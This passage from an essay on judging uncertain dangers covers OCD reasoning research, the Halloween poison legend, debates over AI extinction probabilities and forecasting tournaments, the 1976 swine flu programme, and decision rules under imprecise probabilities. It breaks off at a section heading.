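In 2009 Frederick Aardema and colleagues gave people with and without OCD a story about a possible accident that mixed facts about what had happened with bare possibilities, and asked them as it unfolded how likely the accident was. The possibilities changed the estimates of the people with OCD more. Audet and colleagues gave people scenarios that either did or didn't contain direct evidence for an intrusive thought. *Increased attention allocation to stimuli reflecting end-states of compulsive behaviors* reports that reactions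 to the OCD-related scenarios were more closely related to symptoms when there was no direct evidence. The theory predicts this, since a visibly dirty sink bothers most people. Wong and Grisham devised a reasoning task and gave it to 187 people online. Those who more often drew conclusions about reality from hypothetical causes had more symptoms, even after allowing for general distress. These are correlations, so the reasoning could be a result of the disorder rather than its cause.

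Inference-based therapy tries to correct the reasoning directly. Therapist and patient take the doubt apart, look at where each piece came from, and practise relying on what the patient can see and touch. At least four randomised trials have compared it with other treatments:

- O'Connor and colleagues (2005) assigned 54 patients to this therapy, to another cognitive therapy, or to exposure, in which patients face what they fear without carrying out the ritual. Forty-four finished. All three groups improved, and patients with the firmest obsessional beliefs did better with inference-based therapy than with the other cognitive therapy.
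- Visser and colleagues (2015) took 90 patients with poor insight into their condition and gave them 24 sessions of either inference-based or standard cognitive behavioural therapy. The groups improved about equally. Inference-based therapy did better among the 23 patients with the worst insight, but the researchers only singled out that group afterwards.
- Aardema and colleagues (2022) compared inference-based therapy, standard cognitive therapy and a mindfulness course in 111 patients. All three reduced symptoms, with no significant difference in overall severity at the end.
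- Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 197 patients to inference-based or standard therapy, to test whether the newer one was worse by no more than a small margin. The result was inconclusive, though patients found the newer therapy easier to tolerate.

None of these trials had an untreated group, so they can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without treatment. They also give the theory only modest support. Correcting the faulty reasoning didn't clearly beat a mindfulness course, though one would expect it to if it were the key to recovery.

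None of this research was about people who worry about vaccines or AI, and nobody can diagnose a stranger from an opinion about a public risk. The woman at the door already has good evidence and overrides it. With a new technology, there may be no comparable evidence yet, so telling a worried person to trust their senses doesn't settle whether the worry is reasonable. That person can still ask which of their reasons are about this case and which are about things that happen in general.

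### Poisoned Halloween sweets

Since at least the early 1970s, many American parents have feared that strangers give trick-or-treating children poisoned sweets or apples with razor blades in them. The sociologist Joel Best became sceptical as a graduate student because he couldn't see why anyone would do it. Best recalls that his friends were outraged and told him, "that's just what people like that do".

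Best reasoned that a child's murder by a Halloween stranger would be a big story, so he and a researcher, Gerald Horiuchi, read the coverage from 1958 to 1984 in the main newspapers of New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, plus the Fresno Bee. They found 76 specific incidents but no deaths or severe injuries caused by Halloween sadists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Halloween Distortion* (1985). Two children had died in cases that people first blamed on strangers. A five-year-old who died in 1970 had found heroin at his uncle's home. An eight-year-old who died in 1974 had eaten cyanide that his father put in his sweets. Best presumes that the father expected the legend to make everyone blame a maniac.

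This search would very likely have found such a death, since the father's crime took place in Texas and still made all three big-city papers. If those papers would have reported any such death, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about three deaths for the whole 27 years, given that none were found. With 20 million children going out each year (an invented but modest figure), that is less than 1 in 180 million per child per Halloween. If the papers would have missed half the deaths, the limit doubles but is still tiny. Best has continued the search, and *Halloween Sadism* (Best, 2008) also lists every death he knows of that people first blamed on a sadist. Follow-up stories attributed each one to something else. He says he can't prove that Halloween sadism has never happened, only that it isn't common.

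The same search is much weaker evidence about pins, because newspapers don't report every pin and many reports are false. Best suspected that children planted many of the objects themselves, since a child who "discovers" one gets attention from parents and perhaps the police. His records still included some minor injuries. McGinnis's *Toronto police issue public safety alert after pins and needles found* (November 2026) described two reports from families whose routes had not overlapped. Nobody was hurt, and the police were still investigating. Abendzeitung's *Echter Horror an Halloween* (2026) reported tampered sweets across Germany and one injured child, while Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Halloween-Süßigkeiten* (2026) raised the possibility that children copying a social-media trend were behind some of the cases. These reports give anyone who thought pins in sweets were pure legend some reason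 to take them a little more seriously, but they are hardly evidence at all for deadly poison.

Best published in 1985, but in a 2011 poll 24% of parents with young children were still concerned about poisoned treats. New reasons helped keep the fear going, and Best lists several in Scientific American's *Should Parents Really Be Worried About Rainbow Fentanyl?* In 1982 somebody killed seven people by poisoning packets of the painkiller Tylenol, and commentators told parents to be extra vigilant at Halloween. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, rumours spread that terrorists had bought huge amounts of candy. When Colorado shops began selling cannabis in 2014, Denver police warned about drugged sweets, but afterwards said they knew of no cases. In 2022 the worry was about brightly coloured fentanyl pills. And in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Halloween candy safety warnings* (2026),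 police in New Jersey warned parents after seizing tablets that looked like candy, though the seizure had no link to Halloween.

Some of these were fair reasons to think again. The Tylenol murders showed that someone was willing to poison strangers at random. But Best could find no such deaths at Halloween in 1982 or in the years after. People who became more worried in September should have become less worried in November. Best imagines believers finally falling back on "it isn't impossible, is it?", a mere possibility argument that no number of Halloweens without a death could refute.

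Most of the precautions took little effort. A parent can look through a bag of sweets in five minutes, and the risk of pins alone might justify it. Some precautions were less suited to the danger. A hospital in Van Nuys, California, spent four years X-raying treats for free and never detected any metal, and X-rays wouldn't have shown poison.

### Privileging the hypothesis

Parents worried about poisoned Halloween candy, though cars were a bigger danger. More child pedestrians die on Halloween than on any other day of the year, according to WNYC's *Why the urban legend of contaminated Halloween candy won't disappear* (2023). The evidence did not single out poison from the other things that could hurt a child that night, but people focused on it anyway.

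Yudkowsky named this error "privileging the hypothesis" in a 2009 essay. He imagines a murder in a city of a million people, with no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective admits there are no leads, then suggests considering whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. From then on the discussion is about Snodgrass. He has no alibi, and nobody can prove he is innocent, but the same is true of hundreds of thousands of other people.

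Narrowing a million suspects to ten takes evidence that cuts the field by a factor of 100,000, while going from ten to one takes only another factor of ten. So most of the work in solving the case is finding a name worth discussing, and the detective has skipped it. His colleagues will probably look hard at Snodgrass, find a few odd facts, as they would about anybody, and think the case against him is getting stronger.

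High stakes are a legitimate reason to examine one possibility first, as a pharmacist first checks for a drug interaction that would kill the patient. But as with Hansson's revolver, high stakes don't make the possibility more probable.

In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, the philosopher David Thorstad raised a related doubt about people who search for disasters that could end humanity. Leah Pierson had pointed out that an accurate prediction of moon landings or the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd in 1750, so it might be worth searching through many strange claims for the few true ones. Thorstad replied that it all depends on how likely the searcher is to recognize a true claim and how likely she is to mistake a false one for true. These are the detection probability and the false positive rate again. If 10 of 1,000 strange claims are true, and a careful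 searcher accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, she will accept 9 true claims and 99 false ones. Each claim she accepts then has about an 8% chance of being true, up from 1% before the search, so it is still probably false.

### Why the least understood dangers worry people most

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that people who study threats to humanity's survival worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He had in mind the estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) in the next hundred years at 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals. Astronomers can count asteroids, and climate scientists have models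 and a record of past temperatures. For AI, Garfinkel found mostly loose analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that might be very unlike future ones. Researchers can now study much more capable systems, but they still can't examine the future ones.

This raises the suspicion that people are afraid of AI only because it is obscure. Garfinkel thinks that might well be the explanation, but that the fear might be reasonable anyway. He says that when people first hear of a possible threat to humanity, it can make sense to give it a probability of something like 10%. If they could then get much clearer about it, there would be about a 90% chance that they'd end up less worried. That follows from the equation about the microphone. If study would settle the question completely, a 10% credence has a 10% chance of rising to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to 0%.

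Suppose there are ten unclear hazards, each of which deserves a probability of 10%, and one proves real. A critic could write a funny history of the other nine, quoting the worriers, but all ten estimates would still have been reasonable. If the hazards were independent, there was a 35% chance that none of them would prove real.

Now suppose that researchers have ruled out nine of the dangers but made no progress on the tenth. Its probability stays at 10%, and it moves to the top of the list. Even people who reasoned perfectly would therefore show the pattern that Garfinkel noticed, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone is biased. He adds that they could coherently expect to find the danger overblown if they ever understood it, and still make it their first priority because it is the one they can't yet rule out.

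Thorstad is more critical of this pattern, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable." He agrees that any large risk to humanity this century would have to come from an obscure source, because the better-understood candidates look small, but he doesn't agree that there must be a large risk. He thinks that when the plausible stories fail, people should become less confident in the obscure ones too.

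Thorstad and Sophie Gibert examined this question using the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. If you know that exactly one of 50 sentences is false, and the first 49 turn out to be true, the last one must be false. If you don't know that any is false, finding that 49 are true makes you trust the author more, and so makes you more confident in the fiftieth. Thorstad says that existential risk is like the second case, since nobody has independent evidence that one of the listed disasters is coming.

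Whether the nine cleared cases should lower the probability of the tenth depends on what the ten have in common. If they are unrelated, the tenth stays at 10%. But suppose one group of people came up with all ten by the same method, and that method is equally likely to be fairly good, with 20% of its alarms real, or worthless, with none real. Each alarm then starts at 10%. A fairly good method would produce nine false alarms in a row about 13% of the time, and a worthless one would do so every time. After nine false alarms, the probability that the method is fairly good drops from 50% to about 12%, and the probability that the tenth danger is real drops to about 2.4%.

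AI falls somewhere between. The fear of asteroids came from craters and astronomy, so its decline is almost no evidence about AI. Thorstad's comparison with nanotechnology is closer. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky once warned that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone unless people built a superhuman intelligence first, and later warned that the superhuman intelligence would kill everyone. That should make a listener trust Yudkowsky's warnings somewhat less, but it doesn't weaken the arguments of people who came to the question in other ways. The false alarms also matter less in judging a danger as more direct evidence about it comes in.

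### Signs to check

The most useful question to ask worried people, before the next piece of evidence arrives, is what would make them less worried. The night before *Challenger* flew, Boisjoly could have said that he would worry less if the cold flights had shown no more seal damage than the warm ones. If the danger is obscure, the answer may be that nobody can run the test yet, which is acceptable if the person can describe the test. Someone who can't imagine any result that would reduce their worry is like the man with the microphone.

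The next check is whether the worry shrank after reassuring evidence came in. A small drop can be correct, as when someone lowers their estimate of the risk from 10% to 9.5% after a small trial of a food additive finds no harm. Impatient listeners may take this for stubbornness. It's a bad sign if the worry doesn't shrink at all after a search that the worrier had agreed beforehand was a good one. The physicists who feared igniting the atmosphere became much less afraid after doing the calculations.

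A worry may also be unresponsive to evidence if new reasons for it appear just as the old ones fail. After studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, some campaigners blamed thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that MMR had never contained. American manufacturers had removed it from nearly all routine childhood vaccines by 2001, and autism diagnoses kept rising. Some campaigners then said that children were getting too many vaccines too soon. Each claim was different enough to deserve its own check. But people should become less confident in a belief when a reason for it fails, and by the third replacement a listener can fairly suspect that the conclusion came before the reasons. One test is whether the new reason would worry someone who had never heard the old one.

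Reassurance can fail these checks as badly as alarm can. AECL changed its explanation between the Therac-25 accidents in Ontario and Texas but kept assuring hospitals that the machine was safe.

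## Giving a number, a range or no number

Evidence may not establish how probable a danger is, even when the danger is specific and the people who fear it are open to evidence. Someone who has to report on the danger can give a single probability or a range, or decline to give a number.

In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials involved, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If each of them had written down a number first, they would have seen that they disagreed about the danger and could have asked one another for reasons.

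People can also check numbers against events. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events and forty of them happen, the forecaster's estimates were far too low. Nobody can check a phrase like "serious possibility" this way. But people can compare, check and argue over an invented number as easily as a well-founded one, so these advantages don't help anyone decide which number to give.

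### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

According to the principle of indifference, people who have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. This works for dice and for questions such as whether an even number of people were born in 1984, an example from *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Nothing favours even over odd, so about 50% is a sensible answer.

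With most hazards, somebody has to choose how to divide up the possibilities, and the "bloxors" example showed that the probability can depend on that choice. Using a measured quantity instead of a list of possibilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a manufacturer says only that the average time between a pump's breakdowns is somewhere between 1 and 100 years. The owner wants to know the chance that this average is less than ten years.

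She treats every average interval between 1 and 100 years as equally likely. Intervals shorter than ten years cover 9 of those 99 years, so she gives them a 9% chance. Her deputy treats every rate between 0.01 and 1 breakdowns per year as equally likely. Intervals shorter than ten years correspond to rates above 0.1, which cover 0.90 of the range's 0.99 width, so he gets 91%. A colleague who gives the same chance to "1 to 10 years" as to "10 to 100 years" gets 50%.

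All three applied the principle correctly to the same information. Choosing between their answers takes some knowledge of pumps, which is what they lacked.

### Ranges that never narrow

The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger pulling things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next thing to be toothpaste? The evidence is relevant but doesn't support any particular number. Many philosophers would answer with an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities such as 10% to 80% instead of a single number.

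Unlike a single number, a range can show how little evidence supports an estimate. A person might say 50% about a coin after watching thousands of tosses, and also say 50% about the bag because they have no better estimate. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends ranges, argues that choosing one exact credence in cases like the bag means favouring some considerations over others with no reason or only a very weak one.

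When evidence arrives, a person with a range applies Bayes's rule to every credence in it. In the large trial of a food additive described earlier, finding no liver damage had a likelihood ratio of about 0.105. The table shows how three ranges change after one, two and three such trials, if the trials' errors are independent and none finds any damage.

| Starting range | After one trial | After two | After three |
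|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 80% | 1.2% to 30% | 0.1% to 4.2% | 0.01% to 0.5% |
| 1% to 99% | 0.1% to 91% | 0.01% to 52% | 0.001% to 10% |
| Everything between 0 and 100% | no change | no change | no change |

Philosophers call the result in the bottom row belief inertia. It happens because the widest range includes credences as close to certainty as you like. Someone who began at 99.999% would still be above 99% after all three trials, and someone who began slightly higher would end at 99.999%. The same is true near zero. So a person who expresses complete ignorance as "anywhere from 0 to 1" can never learn from a search, however good it is. That can't be right, because three clean trials are strong evidence that the additive is harmless.

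One fix is to leave out the extremes, as in the first two rows, but then the choice of endpoints needs a justification. After two trials, an upper endpoint of 99% falls to 52%, while one of 99.999% falls only to 99.9%.

Another repair is to discard the starting credences that predicted the evidence badly. Someone who was sure the additive was harmless gave the first clean result a 95% chance. If we keep only the credences that gave it at least half that chance, we drop every starting credence above 56%, and the widest range shrinks to 0–12%. This fixes the inertia, but somebody has to choose another number, the cutoff of one half.

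A range is more useful when there is a reason for each endpoint. From Feynman's evidence on rockets, an engineer could defend a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25 without claiming to know where in that range the true rate lies. Elga thinks credences should be exact, because a person with a range might turn down two bets, offered one after the other, that together guarantee a profit. That is a problem about how to make decisions using a range, and there are several proposed rules for doing so.

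### The case against giving any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such estimates as research or as a guide for private companies. But they think a government that restricts what people can do owes those people an explanation, and that a probability without grounds doesn't provide one. They know of three ways to give a probability grounds, and argue that all three fail here.

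The first way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, called a reference class, as insurers do with car accidents. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect and that the case of AI differs from that of car accidents only in degree.

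The second way is to derive the probability from a theory. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the physics is well understood. Nobody has a comparable theory of the unknowns with AI, which are future inventions and how people will govern them.

The remaining option is to trust the judgment of people with a good record. The largest attempt to do so was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting events over shorter periods. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed with one another, with a quarter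 of them saying 12% or more and a quarter saying 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the participants' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show which of these estimates to trust, even in principle, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly. The other does too, except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%, even if the truth is 1 in a million. The events have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Using a standard score based on the logarithm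 of the probability given to the actual outcome, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

That figure applies when the two people forecast different events, so that most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives about 100,000. Only about 1,000 of those events matter, the ones whose true probability is below 1%. A simpler test uses the rule of three. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of several hundred unrelated disasters and none happens, 1% was probably too high on average.

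So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of exaggeration undetectable, but their conclusion about AI still holds. Nobody has hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes for events like human extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such events.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Those are fair reasons for suspicion, but another of their reasons is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, giving zero to an event that then happens brings an infinite penalty, so they say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But as they explain in a note, the score actually rewards reporting the average. Someone who gives equal weight to 1 in a million and 1% should say about 0.5%. That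 is the correct credence, even though it looks high, for the same reason that Ord and colleagues' corrected figure was so much higher than the experts' 1 in a billion.

Even an honest number can mislead readers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic.

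### Hickman's reply and the tournament's results

Molly Hickman, who helped run the tournament and later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that nobody can avoid forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast, and Hickman asks how large they think the increase would be. She also asks what range they have in mind when they say they want policies that make sense across "a range of possible estimates".

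She adds that numbers help people follow a changing situation. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but those forecasters learned the outcome within three months, and forecasts about 2100 can't be checked that soon.

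Hickman's best point is that giving numbers shows people where they disagree, and one of her examples illustrates this better than she intended. She imagines two people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of such an attack and would raise their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second thinks there is an 80% chance of one and would raise their estimate to 10.2%.

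Only the second person's figures are consistent. As with the hidden microphone, a credence has to equal the average of what it might become. A 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 adds 1 in 100,000 to that average, which is already ten times the first person's starting credence. Either that starting figure is too low or the attack should worry them less. If they had said "very unlikely" throughout, nobody could have found the mistake.

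Hickman also suggests that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI's dangers. The organisers have since been able to test part of this, because by mid-2025 they knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results.

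Both groups had underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had overestimated progress in green technology, for example. Individual forecasters also did no better than a rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. That rule would score well every year until a catastrophe happened.

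The organisers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their worry about the long run. The four AI results favour the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, perhaps by about 3 to 1, given that one burst of progress produced them all. But somebody can expect rapid progress and still think it will be safe. So we can't tell from the track records collected so far whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about this.

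Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants were rewarded for sharing their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

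Giving numbers still narrowed the disagreement. Both groups' medians are high enough to justify a precaution that is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, and too low to justify one that needs 10%. The two groups only have to resolve their disagreement for precautions whose threshold falls between 0.38% and 3%.

### Whether 1% has to be earned

Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell recently argued over who needs evidence for a credence in an unlikely claim, the "time of perils" hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the risk of human extinction is high now but will become very low and stay that way if humanity survives the next few centuries.

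The hypothesis greatly affects the value of preventing extinction. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and in every later one. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add one more. Suppose instead that the risk drops to 1 in a million per century after this one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about a million more, so removing this century's 20% risk would add about 200,000. Someone who gives this second scenario only a 1% chance should expect a gain of about 2,000 centuries, nearly all of it from that unlikely scenario.

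Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, uses this kind of reasoning to criticise Thorstad's earlier argument that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, and that preventing extinction may therefore be less important than people think. Chappell objects that this conclusion requires the hypothesis to be so unlikely that even its huge stakes hardly matter, unless some opposite possibility cancels it out.

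In December 2025 Thorstad replied that Chappell was making what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", which means responding to a lack of evidence for a claim by giving it a modest probability anyway. Thorstad argues that anyone can invent claims with huge stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 1 in 10^100. The time of perils is more plausible, but the versions of it that support the largest estimates combine four claims: the risk is startlingly high now, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will stay down for perhaps a million years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 1 in 100,000. He also warns that using the gambit repeatedly makes the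 overall probability very small, since a case that relies on six separate 1% chances has a probability of 1 in a trillion.

Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who put the figure near zero. The text supports him, since he accepts in a note that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it is warranted. He added that such a low credence is a strong opinion, and that neither side may treat its starting point as correct until the other produces extensive arguments. Thorstad explained that he leaves probabilities out of his academic papers because he doesn't think he has given adequate grounds for any.

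They agree about the arithmetic but still disagree about how probable the hypothesis is and who has to argue for a figure first. In the invented example above, the two stories contribute equally when the credence in the time of perils is 1 in 200,000. If each of Thorstad's four claims has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the hypothesis has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the time of perils still accounts for most of the expected gain. If each has a 1% chance, the hypothesis has a 1 in 100 million chance and contributes almost nothing. Arguing about the four claims separately would be more productive than arguing about whether 1% is a modest number.

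Thorstad argues for starting near zero because there are countless rival claims about the distant future, and most must be very improbable because they can't all be true together. He is right about claims as specific as the carols. But counting rivals doesn't show how probable any one of them is, just as counting stories about the alien starship did not. The claim that the risk falls a long way covers many different futures, and people have an obvious motive to make it true. The fall would not have to be sudden. One reader of Chappell's essay objected that the hypothesis required absurdly small risks in later centuries, but withdrew the objection after working out that a gradual decline would be enough.

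Chappell doesn't justify his figures either. He suggests that humanity might spread to other stars, out of reach of any single disaster, or that safe AI might do more to protect people than to help them cause destruction. Either could lower the risk, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. On a different question, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, he leans towards 1% and thinks anything from 0.1% to 5% is reasonable. He calls these "basically made-up numbers". He reasons that there are several ways to estimate the risk, some of them give alarming answers, and he can't confidently reject those. If he gave a 5% weight to a method that puts the risk at 20%, that alone would contribute 1%, but he would then need a reason for the 5%.

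### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he had swine flu, a type of virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Laboratories confirmed 13 cases at the camp, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Investigators found no person-to-person spread anywhere else.

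*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. The CDC's expert advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody said so at the meeting. Few expected it to be as severe as 1918. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable it was, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean that the probability was more than zero, which he thought was enough to require action. Later the same morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

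If the advisers had stated their odds, Mathews could have seen that spread and severity were separate questions. An adviser who thought there was a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that any pandemic would be as bad as Mathews feared, was giving Mathews's prediction a 1 in 2,500 chance. At the death toll Mathews feared, that is 400 expected deaths. An adviser who put both chances at 20% would have expected 40,000, and the two might have discussed why their estimates differed by a factor of 100.

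On 24 March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Injections began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians had been vaccinated by 16 December. The government then suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and is occasionally fatal. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. The pandemic never came, and during the autumn doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

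None of this proves that the advisers' odds were wrong, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. The worse mistake was to treat two decisions as one. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine in March because they grew it in eggs, which they had to order, but nobody had to decide then to inject it into 200 million people. At the meeting on 10 March one adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stop and store the vaccine instead. He got no answer, and he was not among the experts who met Ford two weeks later. Sencer's staff opposed waiting because they thought air travel would spread the virus across the country faster than people could become immune. But they had settled the point among themselves the day before the 10 March meeting, and Sencer did not invite the advisers to debate it.

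By the end of July, nobody had reported a case anywhere for six months. If Ford had started with a credence of 10%, and a coming pandemic would have had a 70% chance of being detected somewhere by then, his credence should have fallen to about 3%. Neustadt and Fineberg observe in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, that Ford had no grounds to reconsider as long as his officials kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

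A number might not have changed the decision in March. Mathews said afterwards that no politician could have told voters that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to give a number, since they and their colleagues thought that figures without laboratory evidence were unprofessional and would mislead the public. Khan's 15% suggests that they were right to worry about misunderstanding. But hearing that the probability was "unknown" misled Mathews more than any of the advisers' odds could have.

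Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred odds, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. If experts won't give odds, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend Alexander's question as second best: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and announced that injections would start after a second outbreak of a stated size. If one had come, people might have died because of the delay, though officials in some of the more sceptical states later said they could have vaccinated people within two months. There was no second outbreak, so the vaccine would have stayed in storage.

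## Choosing a precaution without an agreed probability

If President Ford's advisers had told him in 1976 that the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, he would still have needed a rule for choosing, because a range of probabilities doesn't give a single expected loss to compare with the cost of a precaution. The rules that philosophers and economists have proposed for such cases give different answers.

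Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000. The decision-makers agree that the probability of the loss is between 0 and 1 in 100, but nobody can narrow the range further.

| | The hazard is real | The hazard is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the precaution** | −1 | −1 |
| **Do nothing** | −1,000 | 0 |

The threshold probability is 1 in 1,000, which lies inside the range, so expected value gives no single answer. If the probability is 0, the precaution wastes 1, but if it is 1 in 100, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, compared with 1 for taking the precaution.

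Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst outcome with the precaution is a loss of 1, and the worst without it is a loss of 1,000, so someone who follows maximin takes the precaution. They don't use the range, and would do the same if the precaution meant a loss of 999 or if everyone knew that the probability was 1 in a billion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an extreme example, in which one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, even if they are 99% sure that the second would yield 15.

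The minimax regret rule favours the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A person's regret is the gap between the outcome they got and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. If the hazard is real, someone who did nothing loses 1,000 when they could have lost 1, so their regret is 999. If it isn't real, someone who took the precaution has a regret of 1. This rule also favours the precaution, but only up to a price of 500. Above that, the regret from wasting the money would be larger than the regret from an avoidable loss.

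*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules that do use the range. Under gamma-maximin, a cautious rule, people calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. Here the lowest values are −1 with the precaution and −10 without it, so they would take the precaution. E-admissibility, a permissive rule, allows any option that is best at some probability in the range. Doing nothing is best below 1 in 1,000 and the precaution is best above it, so people may choose either.

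| Rule | Most that someone following it would pay for the precaution |
|---|---|
| Expected value, at a probability of 0 | 0 |
| Expected value, at a probability of 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Maximin | 1,000 |
| Minimax regret | 500 |
| Gamma-maximin | 10 |
| E-admissibility | any price up to 10, but may also refuse |

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that people without exact probabilities should decide as though the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. In this example, the first reason can justify paying up to 10, since nobody thinks the chance is above 1 in 100. Only someone who cared about almost nothing except the worst outcome could justify paying 999.

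The permissive rule still excludes some choices. Suppose there is also a half-measure that costs 0.6 and prevents half of the loss. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, its total expected cost is 1.1, while the full precaution and doing nothing both cost 1. Below that probability doing nothing is best, and above it the full precaution is best, so the half-measure is never best. A divided committee might still pick it as a compromise, and a looser rule called maximality would allow that. As *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains, maximality excludes an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range, and neither alternative here beats the half-measure at every probability. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) contrasts the two rules. The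 stricter one seems better for this committee, because no member could name a probability in the range at which the half-measure is best.

### When the precaution could cause the same loss

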